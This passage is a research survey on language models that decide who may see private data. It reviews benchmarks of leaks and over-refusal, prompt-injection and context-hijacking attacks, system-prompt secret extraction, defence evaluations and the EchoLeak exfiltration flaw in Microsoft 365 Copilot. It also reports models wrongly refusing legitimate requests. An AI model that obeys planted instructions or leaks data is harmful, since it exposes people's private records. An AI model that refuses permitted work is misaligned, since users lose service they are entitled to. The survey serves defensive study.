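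The first test covered six generic models, which had not seen anyone's privacy statement. The models matched the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of requests, and GPT-4.1 scored highest. All six allowed every essential request. The majority of participants refused four of the six unnecessary requests, whereas GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Some models accepted any justification that sounded plausible, for example that a booking app needs the user's location because it is a location-based service.

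The majority is a poor guide to what one person wants. More than three quarters of participants agreed in only four of the 15 situations without an expected answer. Generic GPT-4o matched 66.49% of individual decisions, and one participant agreed with the generic Mistral model only 27% of the time. Adding each person's privacy statement raised GPT-4o's match rate to 70.42% and Mistral's from 67.40% to 69.93%. A system that refused everything would have matched 56%. Although the average gain was small, agreement rose by up to 55 percentage points for some people and fell by up to 33 for others. Those who gained most included people with strong views who acted on them, while some of those whose agreement fell had made decisions that contradicted their statements.

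Personalisation reduced GPT-4o's wrongful releases, where it allowed what the user had refused, from 16.4% to 10.4% of all decisions, but raised wrongful refusals from 17.2% to 19.2%. If a phone had all 14 apps from the study and each asked for all six permissions, the personalised model would grant about eight permissions that the owner would have refused and refuse about 17 that the owner would have granted. This estimate uses the error rates for requests without a described situation.

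Some of these disagreements may be the user's mistakes. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants the model's reasoning in 611 cases where the two had disagreed about allowing access. Participants preferred the model's choice in 49% of them and rejected it in 42%. They were much more willing to switch when the model had been stricter than they were (60%) than when it had been more permissive (27%). From such feedback and the expected answers, the researchers estimated that the model succeeded between 79% and 99% of the time, depending on the type of request. For requests without a situation, for example, they added 55% of the disagreements to the 71% of cases where model and user agreed, which gives 87%. But that 55% comes from 195 cases, and participants had just read the model's argument, which may have been persuasive without being right. The true success rate probably lies between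 the 70% figure and these higher estimates.

Following a user's stated wishes can also make decisions less safe. Participants allowed 45% of the unnecessary requests, and one wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs". A model that takes this literally will grant requests that a generic model would refuse. With personalisation, the share of unnecessary requests that Mistral allowed but the user had refused rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. When a gatekeeper controls a whole archive, a data owner who is relaxed about privacy may also be giving away information about other people.

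Referring doubtful cases to the user helped. When GPT-4o could grant access only at full confidence, it decided 64% of requests and never allowed one that the user had refused, although 30% of its decisions were wrongful refusals. The absence of wrongful grants might not hold for new requests, because the researchers measured it on the same data they used to compare thresholds. The method also depends on the model, since GPT-4.1's confidence had no detectable relation to how many users agreed with it, and the probabilities the method needs are not available for GPT-5.

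The apps in the study asked for more than they needed, as real apps do, but the study excluded prompt injection by design.

### Requests inside an organisation

In a company, the right answer to a request for information often depends on the requester's job. Hemken, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, had GPT-4o-mini invent 1,864 email requests based on real emails from the energy company Enron. Each request came with a rule and a correct answer, and half the correct answers were refusals. In one request, a marketing employee asks for the fees in a particular deal, but the rule reserves them for finance and accounting staff, certain executives and auditors. The researchers checked 300 requests by hand for the test and also turned them into dialogues. They assumed that requesters were who they claimed to be and were not trying to trick the model.

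The models tested were Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. With two worked examples and exactly the right rule in the prompt, Llama 3 decided 87% of the emails correctly and GPT-4o-mini 90%. Without a rule, Llama 3 scored 76% and GPT-4o-mini 85%.

A real gatekeeper would need to search a whole rulebook for the rule that applies. When the prompt contained every rule in the dataset, Llama 3's score fell to 60%, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 85%. When retrieval software supplied only the rule it ranked as the closest match, the models scored between 52% and 61%, barely better than chance. One of the two retrieval methods often picked rules that shared a prominent word with the request, such as an email address, but were otherwise unrelated to it. Without worked examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 87% when given only rules that permit access and 64% when given only rules that forbid it. Hemken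 and colleagues count wrongful releases and wrongful refusals together, so it isn't clear whether the prohibitions made the model too strict.

Further training on the other 1,564 requests raised Llama 3's score to 98%. When 23 master's students judged 20 of the requests with the rule, they got 79% right. Without any rule, the students got 56%, and the researchers concluded that there was no real correct answer, yet the trained model still scored 96%. It had probably learned patterns in how the program wrote the requests. Hemken and colleagues warn that many of the requests share a similar structure. Training on other material can make a model worse at this task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that, after training to be more helpful, volunteered private details such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

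*OrgAccess* (Sanyal, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around 40 kinds of workplace permission. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues) reports that even GPT-4.1 struggled with it when several rules applied at once. Klisura and colleagues chose database queries for their own test because software can check exactly which tables and columns a role may read. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that wrongful refusals of database queries matter as well as wrongful releases.

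Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, measured both kinds of error in 26 models. Each model guarded a resource such as a salary database and had a list of the people allowed to see it. Simulated users made requests over several rounds. Some users falsely claimed to be authorised, so this test is not entirely free of attackers. The privacy score measures how well a model avoids unauthorised disclosure, and the utility score measures how well it serves authorised users. Both scores run up to 100.

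| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never gave out restricted data, but it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 protected data better than Sonnet 4.5 but was less useful to authorised users. GLM-5.3, an open model, did well at both protecting data and serving authorised users, so the other models' losses are avoidable. Still, the correct decision depended on a fixed list of names, so ordinary code could have checked the list and never given an unauthorised person access to the database.

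### Choosing what to leave out

The prospective employer from the Dropbox example is allowed to see the customer's work history but not the hospital stay in the same records. Tests based on contextual integrity measure whether a model can make this distinction. In ConfAIde, an early test from 2024, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate settings 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). PrivacyLens, also from 2024, tested models that act as assistants and found substantial leaks even when the models were instructed to protect privacy.

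Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented ten people with about 147 facts each. They gave a model all the facts about one person and asked it to write to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. Some facts were appropriate for one recipient but not another. High blood pressure, for example, belongs in a message to the doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. They ran each task five times and measured the share of facts that the model ever revealed to someone who shouldn't have them. The share was 25% for GPT-5, 44% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o leaked the least, at 15%, but included only 44% of the facts that the messages needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Models usually chose the right subject but gave too much detail, as when a message about employee benefits included the case number of the person's divorce.

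An office search often turns up both items that the recipient of a message needs and items that should stay private. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as assistants that search emails, chats and meeting notes before writing to someone. Each task involved four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. GPT-5 disclosed at least one sensitive item in 28% of cases and Grok-3 in 51%. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16%, but conveyed only 53% of the needed items, against 93% for GPT-5. The models leaked more in messages to a superior than in messages to staff. When the user told GPT-5 which sources to consult but had not checked them for sensitive content, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled, and GPT-5 conveyed fewer of the needed items.

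*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on 117 tasks involving a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The model sent all 12 items, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. The table gives the share of tasks in which a model included everything needed, leaked at least one private item, or refused.

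| Model | Included everything needed | Leaked | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 leaked in 32% of the tasks it did not refuse, compared with 14% for Opus 4.7. When the refused tasks are included, GPT-5.4 looks almost as careful as Opus. These percentages are useful only for comparing models, because Goel and Gurevych used an automated search that kept the tasks on which other models had leaked. The tasks are therefore much harder than a random sample of everyday requests.

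The three studies differ on whether leakage can be reduced without withholding information the recipient needs. Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of extra instructions on three models. One set told the model to list the recipient and what that recipient may appropriately receive before writing. It cut average leakage in attempted tasks from 52% to 16% and raised the share of outputs with everything needed from 63% to 86%. In CI-Work, privacy instructions reduced the share of cases in which GPT-5 leaked from 28% to 21–22%, but it then conveyed only 81% to 85% of the needed items. In CIMemories, too, GPT-5 leaked less only by leaving out more of what the recipient needed. Goel and Gurevych's gain may be larger partly because their tasks were selected for causing leaks, which left more room for improvement.

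Larger models did not reliably prevent leaks either. In CIMemories, larger Qwen models did better, but the gains levelled off. In CI-Work, the larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller ones overlooked sensitive details in long documents. Step-by-step reasoning reduced leaks for a Qwen model in CIMemories but made little difference to GPT-5 in CI-Work.

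Goel and Gurevych also had a second model remove private items from each draft before it went out. Leakage fell from 38% to 10%, but the share of outputs that included everything the task required fell from 63% to 23%, because the second model had no information about those requirements.

### How errors add up

A low error rate for one request can become a high one over many. If a gatekeeper wrongly releases a fact with probability $p$ each time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful release in $n$ requests is

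$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With an error rate of 1%, this is 18% after 20 requests and 63% after 100.

Real errors are partly correlated across runs. In CIMemories, the share of facts that GPT-5 had revealed to some wrong recipient grew from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running every task five times raised it to 25.1%. Five runs would have exposed about 40% of facts ($1-0.904^5$) if each fact had an independent 9.6% chance of leaking in every run, and only 9.6% if the same facts had leaked every time. The actual share lies between these, so some facts leak more readily than others, but chance still affects which ones leak in a given run. One test run without a leak is therefore weak evidence that a fact is safe. A gatekeeper could prevent some of this accumulation by storing its first answer and returning it when the same person asks again.

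The leaked facts in CIMemories were spread across many recipients, so no single recipient received a quarter of a person's secrets. Privacy protection can also weaken during long conversations with the same people. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, although dishonest requests contributed to the decline. A growing archive also makes errors more likely. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added facts that a task did not need, GPT-5 leaked more, and its messages became no more complete.

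### Who decides the right answer

All these error rates depend on an answer key, and people often disagree about what belongs in it. For CIMemories, GPT-5 wrote the key by playing three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This removes many arguable labels, but it also leaves out the cases where a gatekeeper most needs judgement. Having GPT-5 write the key may also have favoured GPT-5, which was one of the models they tested.

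Human judgement is an imperfect standard for release decisions. In CI-Work, annotators agreed with the labels between 82.5% and 95% of the time, and the model that scored the answers agreed with people 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little. People are also inconsistent with their own choices. Groschupp and colleagues asked some participants which permissions they had granted on their own phones, and these participants allowed only 77% of the same permissions in the study. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that models' judgements of privacy norms also change with small variations, and argues that any system that leaves the decision to a model inherits this inconsistency.

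Most of the tests also use made-up people, companies and records. The smartphone study had real participants, but their choices had no effect on their data. A deployed gatekeeper's error rate would depend on what people ask it. A gatekeeper for a family archive that mostly handles requests for holiday photographs would face easier decisions than one for a personnel office. Norms also differ between organisations and cultures, so a model may do well against one answer key and badly against another. Tests of database permissions avoid most of these problems because they have definite answers, but conventional software can already enforce such permissions. Deciding whether to mention the customer's hospital stay is a better test of a model's judgement, but the answer is much harder to mark.

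## Tests with an attacker

A requester who lies can get private data out of a model that would have refused the same request made honestly. Researchers have measured this since at least 2024, often by having a second language model play the attacker. Most models in these tests disclosed data they had been told to protect. Some of the newest models withstood every attack the researchers tried, but their task was simpler than a gatekeeper's because the secret was a code that nobody was allowed to see.

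### A false story about the situation

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a restaurant table. The restaurant may need a name, a phone number and any allergies, but it doesn't need a list of the customer's medications. The assistant can't always withhold that list, because it has to give it to a doctor. A dishonest restaurant can therefore try to convince the assistant that sharing the list is appropriate. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues call this context hijacking in *AirGapAgent* (2024). In one of their examples, the restaurant claimed that aliens had invaded and that an answer would help to save Earth.

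They consider this harder to prevent than ordinary jailbreaking, where the attacker tries to make a model break a rule that has no exceptions, such as never explaining how to build a bomb. Most private facts can rightly be shared in some situation, so the attacker only has to describe such a situation.

To measure the effect, the researchers had Google's Gemini Ultra invent 20 people with 26 facts each. They wrote eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering a recruiter, and Gemini labelled which facts were appropriate to share for each. Some labels were odd; holiday preferences, for example, were labelled appropriate for a job interview on the grounds that an employer might need them to plan shifts. Gemini also wrote the false stories for the attacker, who could send only one message. A simple assistant had all the facts in its prompt and an instruction to share only what the task required.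 The table shows how often each model protected private facts, counting only the 20 facts and six tasks with the clearest answers.

| Model | Simple assistant, honest wording | Simple assistant, false story | AirGapAgent, false story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

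The false stories made the models more compliant in general. GPT-4 answered 80% of the appropriate questions when the restaurant asked plainly and all of them when the restaurant added a story.

AirGapAgent, the proposed remedy, divides the work between two models. Before any contact with the restaurant, a model called the minimiser reads the user's task $t$ and all the user's data $U$, and selects the facts that the task needs. The task and the data together form the base context. A different model then talks to the restaurant. It works in the full context, which consists of the task and the restaurant's question $q$, but it has only the selected facts. If $M$ is the minimiser and $A$ the model that talks, the answer is

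$$A\big(q,\;t,\;M(t,U)\big).$$

Since $q$ never reaches $M$, an attacker who tells a false story can extract at most the facts that $M$ has already selected. This argument doesn't depend on how good the talking model is, so it also applies to the successors of the older models in the table.

The minimiser sometimes leaves out facts that the task needs. With Gemini Ultra, the simple assistant answered 98.9% of the appropriate questions when the restaurant asked honestly, while AirGapAgent answered 88.7%. With GPT-4, the difference was less than one percentage point. Bagdasarian and colleagues add an escalation step in which the agent can ask the user to approve or refuse the release of a missing fact. Their usefulness scores do not take this step into account. Escalation also exposes the user to the attacker's story, which could deceive them as phishing messages do.

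On the more debatable facts and tasks, the separation helped even without an attack, raising Gemini Ultra's protection from 78.5% to 92.8%. Under attack, AirGapAgent's protection on the whole dataset was 93% with multiple-choice answers and 84% with free-text answers. Part of that difference is probably not leakage, because the free-text score counts anything other than a refusal as a failure. For example, the minimiser never passed on the fact about pet ownership, but AirGapAgent still scored only 30% on it, apparently because the model made up pets.

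The design depends heavily on the task description. When the researchers replaced each task with a broad area such as "recommendations", average protection against honestly worded questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. This is a serious problem for a gatekeeper that answers strangers. In the Dropbox example, the customer has set no task before the prospective employer writes, so the gatekeeper has no base context to work from. The customer could select data in advance for each kind of requester, but a label such as "employers" is about as vague as "recommendations".

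The base context is also safe only if the user's own data is trustworthy. Bagdasarian and colleagues assume that it is. Their data was a tidy list of facts, but a real mailbox could contain an indirect injection aimed at the minimiser.

### Data that stays within reach

AirGapAgent's guarantee holds only if the talking model has no other way to get the data. Many current agents work in the user's browser, where they can reach whatever the user is logged in to. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants to return a purchase and gives the agent only the item, the date and the reason. The agent can still reach the order history and payment details through the logged-in account. If the shop's form asks for something the user didn't provide, a person would probably leave the field blank, but an agent tends to look for the answer. While searching, it reads other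 private information, and the form's help text can encourage it to add some of that too.

The shop can get an agent to disclose personal data through a visible form with plausible questions, without any hidden instructions. Cheong and colleagues tested this on three browser agents and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, in recruitment, shopping, travel and healthcare. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. Some of the disclosed data concerned other people who had never dealt with the website, such as travelling companions or a job applicant's referees.

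Telling the agents to use only authorised sources helped somewhat, but their task completion rate fell to 30%. A check on every field just before the agent submitted the form worked much better, removing more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering the completion rate further. The researchers had fixed in advance which fields each of their four scenarios required, whereas a general-purpose system would have to work this out for every new form.

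Websites can also extract personal data with hidden instructions. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) added such instructions to copies of real web pages and tested them on 177 steps in which an agent had to enter personal details. In the most successful variant, the agent typed the targeted detail into the attacker's field 70% of the time. With GPT-4V, a 2023 model, the attacker obtained the user's entire request in up to 16% of steps. A warning in the system prompt did not prevent the attack. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but this kind of attack is still relevant to any gatekeeper that reads web pages or attachments.

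### Long conversations and other agents

An attacker can do little with a single message. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) lets the attacker continue the conversation. In one scenario, a hospital's assistant answers an insurer's questions about a heart patient. The assistant's prompt contains the patient's records and marks each fact as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose. The attacker is a model that plans its questions and revises the plan after each answer. A third model is given the secret and checks the conversation for leaks.

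The researchers count a leak as explicit if the assistant states the protected fact, and as implicit if the attacker can infer it with high confidence. For example, mentioning an antidepressant and regular psychotherapy implicitly leaks a diagnosis of depression.

The attacker obtained the protected fact in up to 75% of conversations. Carefully written single-message attacks failed in the same tests. The chance of a leak per exchange was highest after 10 to 20 exchanges and then declined. A limit on the length of conversations, like the one in Gooen's proposal, might therefore end many of these attacks before a leak is most likely, but only if the requester can't continue the conversation the next day.

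An attacker model with 70 billion parameters was almost twice as likely to succeed as one with 8 billion. A leak rate therefore depends partly on the attacker, and a gatekeeper that passes a test today may do worse against next year's models even if it hasn't changed.

The requester may be an agent that negotiates for a person or company. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) simulates this with three agents: one whose data is at stake, one that holds the data and one that tries to obtain it over several turns. The agent whose data is at stake never gives consent, so every release is wrong, which makes the results easy to score. However, a data holder that refused every request would get a perfect score.

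Malicious requests appear to be especially effective when they fit naturally into a conversation. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) cites ConVerse, a test that hides such requests in plausible exchanges between agents. The tested agents violated someone's privacy up to 88% of the time and allowed a security breach up to 60% of the time.

Models may also treat a program differently from a person. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that models leak more personal data to agents than to humans making the same requests. The tests use invented medical, financial, legal and company records. The main experiment has 3,464 prompts and responses, but its four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024. If current models have the same tendency, a gatekeeper needs to verify whether a requester is a person or a program before the model reads any claim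 about it.

### A code that nobody may see

The broadest of the recent tests is Nevan, from *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026). The researchers gave 363 models a random 16-character code in the system prompt and told them never to reveal it in any form, so the models did not have to judge who should receive it. The models came from the October 2026 catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. The attacker, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, tried to obtain the exact code, as in the capture-the-flag games that security specialists use for practice. A researcher directed the agent for most of the campaign.

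Once a model had leaked its code, the agent moved on to those that were left:

| Stage | Models that leaked for the first time |
|---|---|
| Techniques chosen in advance | 234 |
| Techniques from published research | 2 |
| Agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 |
| Agent with a researcher steering it | 1 |

In total, 296 models leaked. This was 86% of the models the agent could test, which excludes 17 that were unavailable or couldn't take part in a text conversation. In most cases a single message was enough to cause the leak. The attacker didn't need to be stronger than its targets, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the models that leaked.

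Fifty models did not leak, including all the versions of GPT-6 in the catalogue, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and Grok 4.6 and 4.7. The agent and the researcher kept attacking these and a few other models in about 2,700 further conversations, which produced the single capture in the last row of the table. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 leaked. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 leaked even though GPT-5 had not. GLM-5.3 also leaked, although it had protected data well and still served authorised users in the test by Yang and colleagues.

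Serpa and colleagues caution that a leak shows only that a model put a user's request above its system prompt at least once. It doesn't show how often this would happen, or that the model would give out a medical record as readily as a meaningless string. A model that passed the test may still fail against a technique that nobody tried. The count also leaves out partial leaks, and one of the 50, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, leaked part of its code.

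A random code may be harder for models to guard than a diagnosis, because their training gives them reasons to protect a diagnosis. But the test's rule, "never reveal this", is the simplest possible one. A gatekeeper has to release the diagnosis to some people, and context hijacking exploits that exception. The 50 models have shown that they can keep a secret under pressure, but nobody has yet published an equally broad test of whether they can tell if the person asking is giving a true story or a false one.

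### Which defences held

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared defences instead of models. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, played both attacker and defender. The defender's system prompt contained three secrets, such as a login token. In each round the attacker sent ten messages, then rewrote the most successful ones and tried some new approaches. The researchers stopped when a reply disclosed nearly everything, or after 500 rounds. They tested nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks.

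| Defence | Messages before near-complete disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | about 90 |
| Screening messages with fixed patterns and a second model | about 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | about 490 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | about 840 |
| Telling the model to rank the system prompt above the user | about 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | about 2,770 |
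| All of the above defences together | none in 5,000 |
| Output filter in ordinary code | none in 5,000 |
| Everything, including the output filter | none in 5,000 |

Deep and colleagues emphasise the output filter, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks over three runs. A score of zero was almost certain, however, because the filter and the scoring program look for nearly the same thing. The filter blocks any reply that contains a piece of the system prompt, and the scoring program counts a leak when it finds a secret, the assistant's name or seven consecutive words of the prompt. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model had reworded, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Glukhov and colleagues used coded replies to prove that filtering by meaning can't be guaranteed to work.

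Such a filter still helps protect a passport number or a password, because the attacker has to get the model to output it in a disguised form. It is much less useful for hiding a hospital stay, which a model can describe in many ways.

The combination without the output filter did better than the paper suggests. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst reply scored only 0.1 on a scale where each complete secret counts for 0.3. So no complete secret got out, even though most of these defences had failed individually within 3,000 messages. This was one run against one model, and it doesn't show whether another 5,000 messages would have extracted a complete secret.

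The researchers also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 100 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also disclosed all three secrets, but reached its worst score only after about 3,000 messages. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's better result could be partly due to a weaker or more reluctant attacker.

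Both this study and Nevan end by advising against putting secrets in the prompt. A gatekeeper can only partly follow this advice, because its model has to read private records to decide what to release. But it can avoid loading records that no version of the request could justify. AirGapAgent's minimiser tries to do this, and designs with code-enforced rules do it more strictly.

### Why the number of attempts matters

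In published tests, attackers who adapt to a defence have often beaten it. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts and some description of the attacker.

The chance of a leak grows with repeated attempts, as it does with accidental errors over many requests, but an attacker makes the attempts deliberately. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. A success rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. One success is enough, because the data owner can't take back a disclosed diagnosis. The attempts cost almost nothing when software writes the messages.

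Short tests hide this. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the tester can only rule out, with 95% confidence, success rates above roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 250 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 1.2%. Real attackers also learn, which makes a short test even less informative. Deep and colleagues tested a prompt with security rules at both ends. In the first 250 messages, 0.4% of attempts leaked anything, and the attacker obtained only a fragment of the instructions. By message 2,770, the rate was 3.8% and the attacker had nearly all of them. Leakage scores stayed near zero for most of the campaign and then jumped in a single round, so an operator who watched only for serious leaks would have had no warning.

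A gatekeeper can make attacks harder to repeat, which a public chatbot usually can't. Under Gooen's limit of three conversations a day, 2,770 attempts would take two and a half years if each conversation counts as one attempt. That is a real obstacle for a prying relative, but a smaller one for an organisation with hundreds of accounts or anyone who can practise privately on the same open model. Repeated failures also appear in the log, and locking an account after several suspicious requests would inconvenience honest requesters little.

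### Exceptions that someone is allowed to make

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) measured how well models resist improper requests and how well they obey proper ones. A gatekeeper needs to do both, because if it ignored every request to depart from its rules, it would also block exceptions the data owner sometimes wants, such as letting one employer see a reference that is normally private. The study looked at hiring, where a recruiter may ask a model to assess a candidate but only certain administrators may waive a requirement. This structure is close to a gatekeeper's, with CVs in place of requests for data.

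The study tested four open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. For requests from inside the company, it used 56 CVs, half of which lacked three required qualifications. When an ordinary recruiter told the models to drop a requirement and shortlist the candidate, they complied about 65% of the time. But the prompt didn't say that recruiters lacked the authority to do this, so the models were arguably only following instructions. When the prompt stated the permissions, compliance fell to 6%.

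Marking the user's text lowered it further, to about 1%. The software replaced the spaces in that text with a symbol so that the model could recognise what the user had written. With permissions and marking together, three of the four models still carried out every request from a real administrator. GPT-OSS-120B also rejected every unauthorised request, including those from users who only claimed to be administrators. A model can therefore resist attacks well and still allow legitimate exceptions, at least when the software identifies the user to the model.

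Candidates can also plant instructions in their CVs. Without protection, compliance with such text reached about 96%. Roy and colleagues report that defences reduced it to below 6%, but the effect varied widely between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, a warning that the CV was only evidence alone stopped every attempt. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the planted text even when the software added both a warning and marking.

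All these attacks used fixed wording, and the researchers did not test attackers who adapted to the defences. The 1% and 6% figures are comparable to those from the early rounds of the Swept AI study, before its attacker had learned much. The permissions worked only because the model followed them. As in the test by Yang and colleagues, ordinary code could have enforced them instead. Text inside a CV is harder to control with code, because the model has to read the CV to do its job.

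The audit also compared the models' stated reasons with the CVs. An attack reversed the decision in 93 cases, and in every one the justification contained a new fault. In one case, a model that had correctly listed a qualification as missing listed it as present after the attack. When the decision stayed the same, new faults appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. A data owner who reads only the reasons in a gatekeeper's log could therefore find a manipulated release convincing, but checking those reasons against the original records would give the owner a good chance of noticing the manipulation.

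## Leaks reported in deployed products

Microsoft, Atlassian and Meta have had to repair AI products that could give private data to outsiders. Security researchers found the flaws in Microsoft's and Atlassian's assistants. Hackers found the one in Meta's support tool for Instagram and used it for about six weeks before the company noticed. Meta's tool was the closest of the three to a gatekeeper, because it could give people access to accounts.

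### The confused deputy

The basic fault is older than language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes how it destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the billing records, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the customer's, so the compiler overwrote the records.

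According to Hardy, the code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had some authority from the customer and some of its own, but no way to indicate which it was using. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have needed a capability for the billing file to misdirect the output there.

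An office assistant built on a language model has the same problem. It opens files with an employee's authority, but it may follow instructions from anyone whose text it reads. Capabilities work in a compiler because its code can keep the customer's request separate from its own tasks, but a model can't do this reliably. David C therefore wants designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the model's input can use every tool the model has.

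### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is at risk if it has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

One of his examples is a connector that lets models work with GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could also open private code and propose changes in a way that exposed that code to outsiders. This single tool had all three capabilities. Users can also create the combination by connecting several tools that are each harmless alone, and then no vendor can fix it.

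Willison listed 17 such disclosures from April 2023 to June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. After such a fix, an attacker could still manipulate the model but could no longer collect the data that way.

A gatekeeper can only partly adopt this repair, because it has all three capabilities by design and could not work with every exit closed. Closing every exit except the reply to a logged-in requester would still help, because someone who planted instructions in the owner's mailbox would receive nothing unless they could also see that reply. It would not protect against a requester who manipulates the model directly.

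### Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw from Aim's disclosure and other public reports.

Copilot could read the employee's email and every file the employee could open. The attacker needed no account with the company and only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its retrieval software could fetch that email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential details into its answer, formatted so that the employee's software sent those details to the attacker's server when it displayed the answer. The flaw is called "zero-click" because the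 employee didn't have to open a link or an attachment, though they did have to use Copilot.

Microsoft had three relevant safeguards: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed links to outside sites, and a browser rule that limited which servers Copilot's answers could contact. Aim got around all three. The filter and the browser rule were ordinary code, which follows its rules reliably but can't handle cases the rules leave out. None of the three tracked whether the data in an answer came from a confidential file. Reddy and Gujral recommend access control based on where data came from, among other remedies.

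Microsoft deployed a complete fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, and customers didn't have to do anything. The public advisory followed on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It classifies the flaw as command injection, although David C considers this comparison with older attacks misleading.

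Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless describe it as the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system. They say earlier attacks, by contrast, had produced no confirmed breaches, but by their own account neither did EchoLeak. Researchers had also been demonstrating similar leaks in production systems since 2023, as Willison's list shows. EchoLeak is evidence that a well-defended product could leak data without the user clicking anything, but it is weaker evidence that prompt injection had begun to cause real losses.

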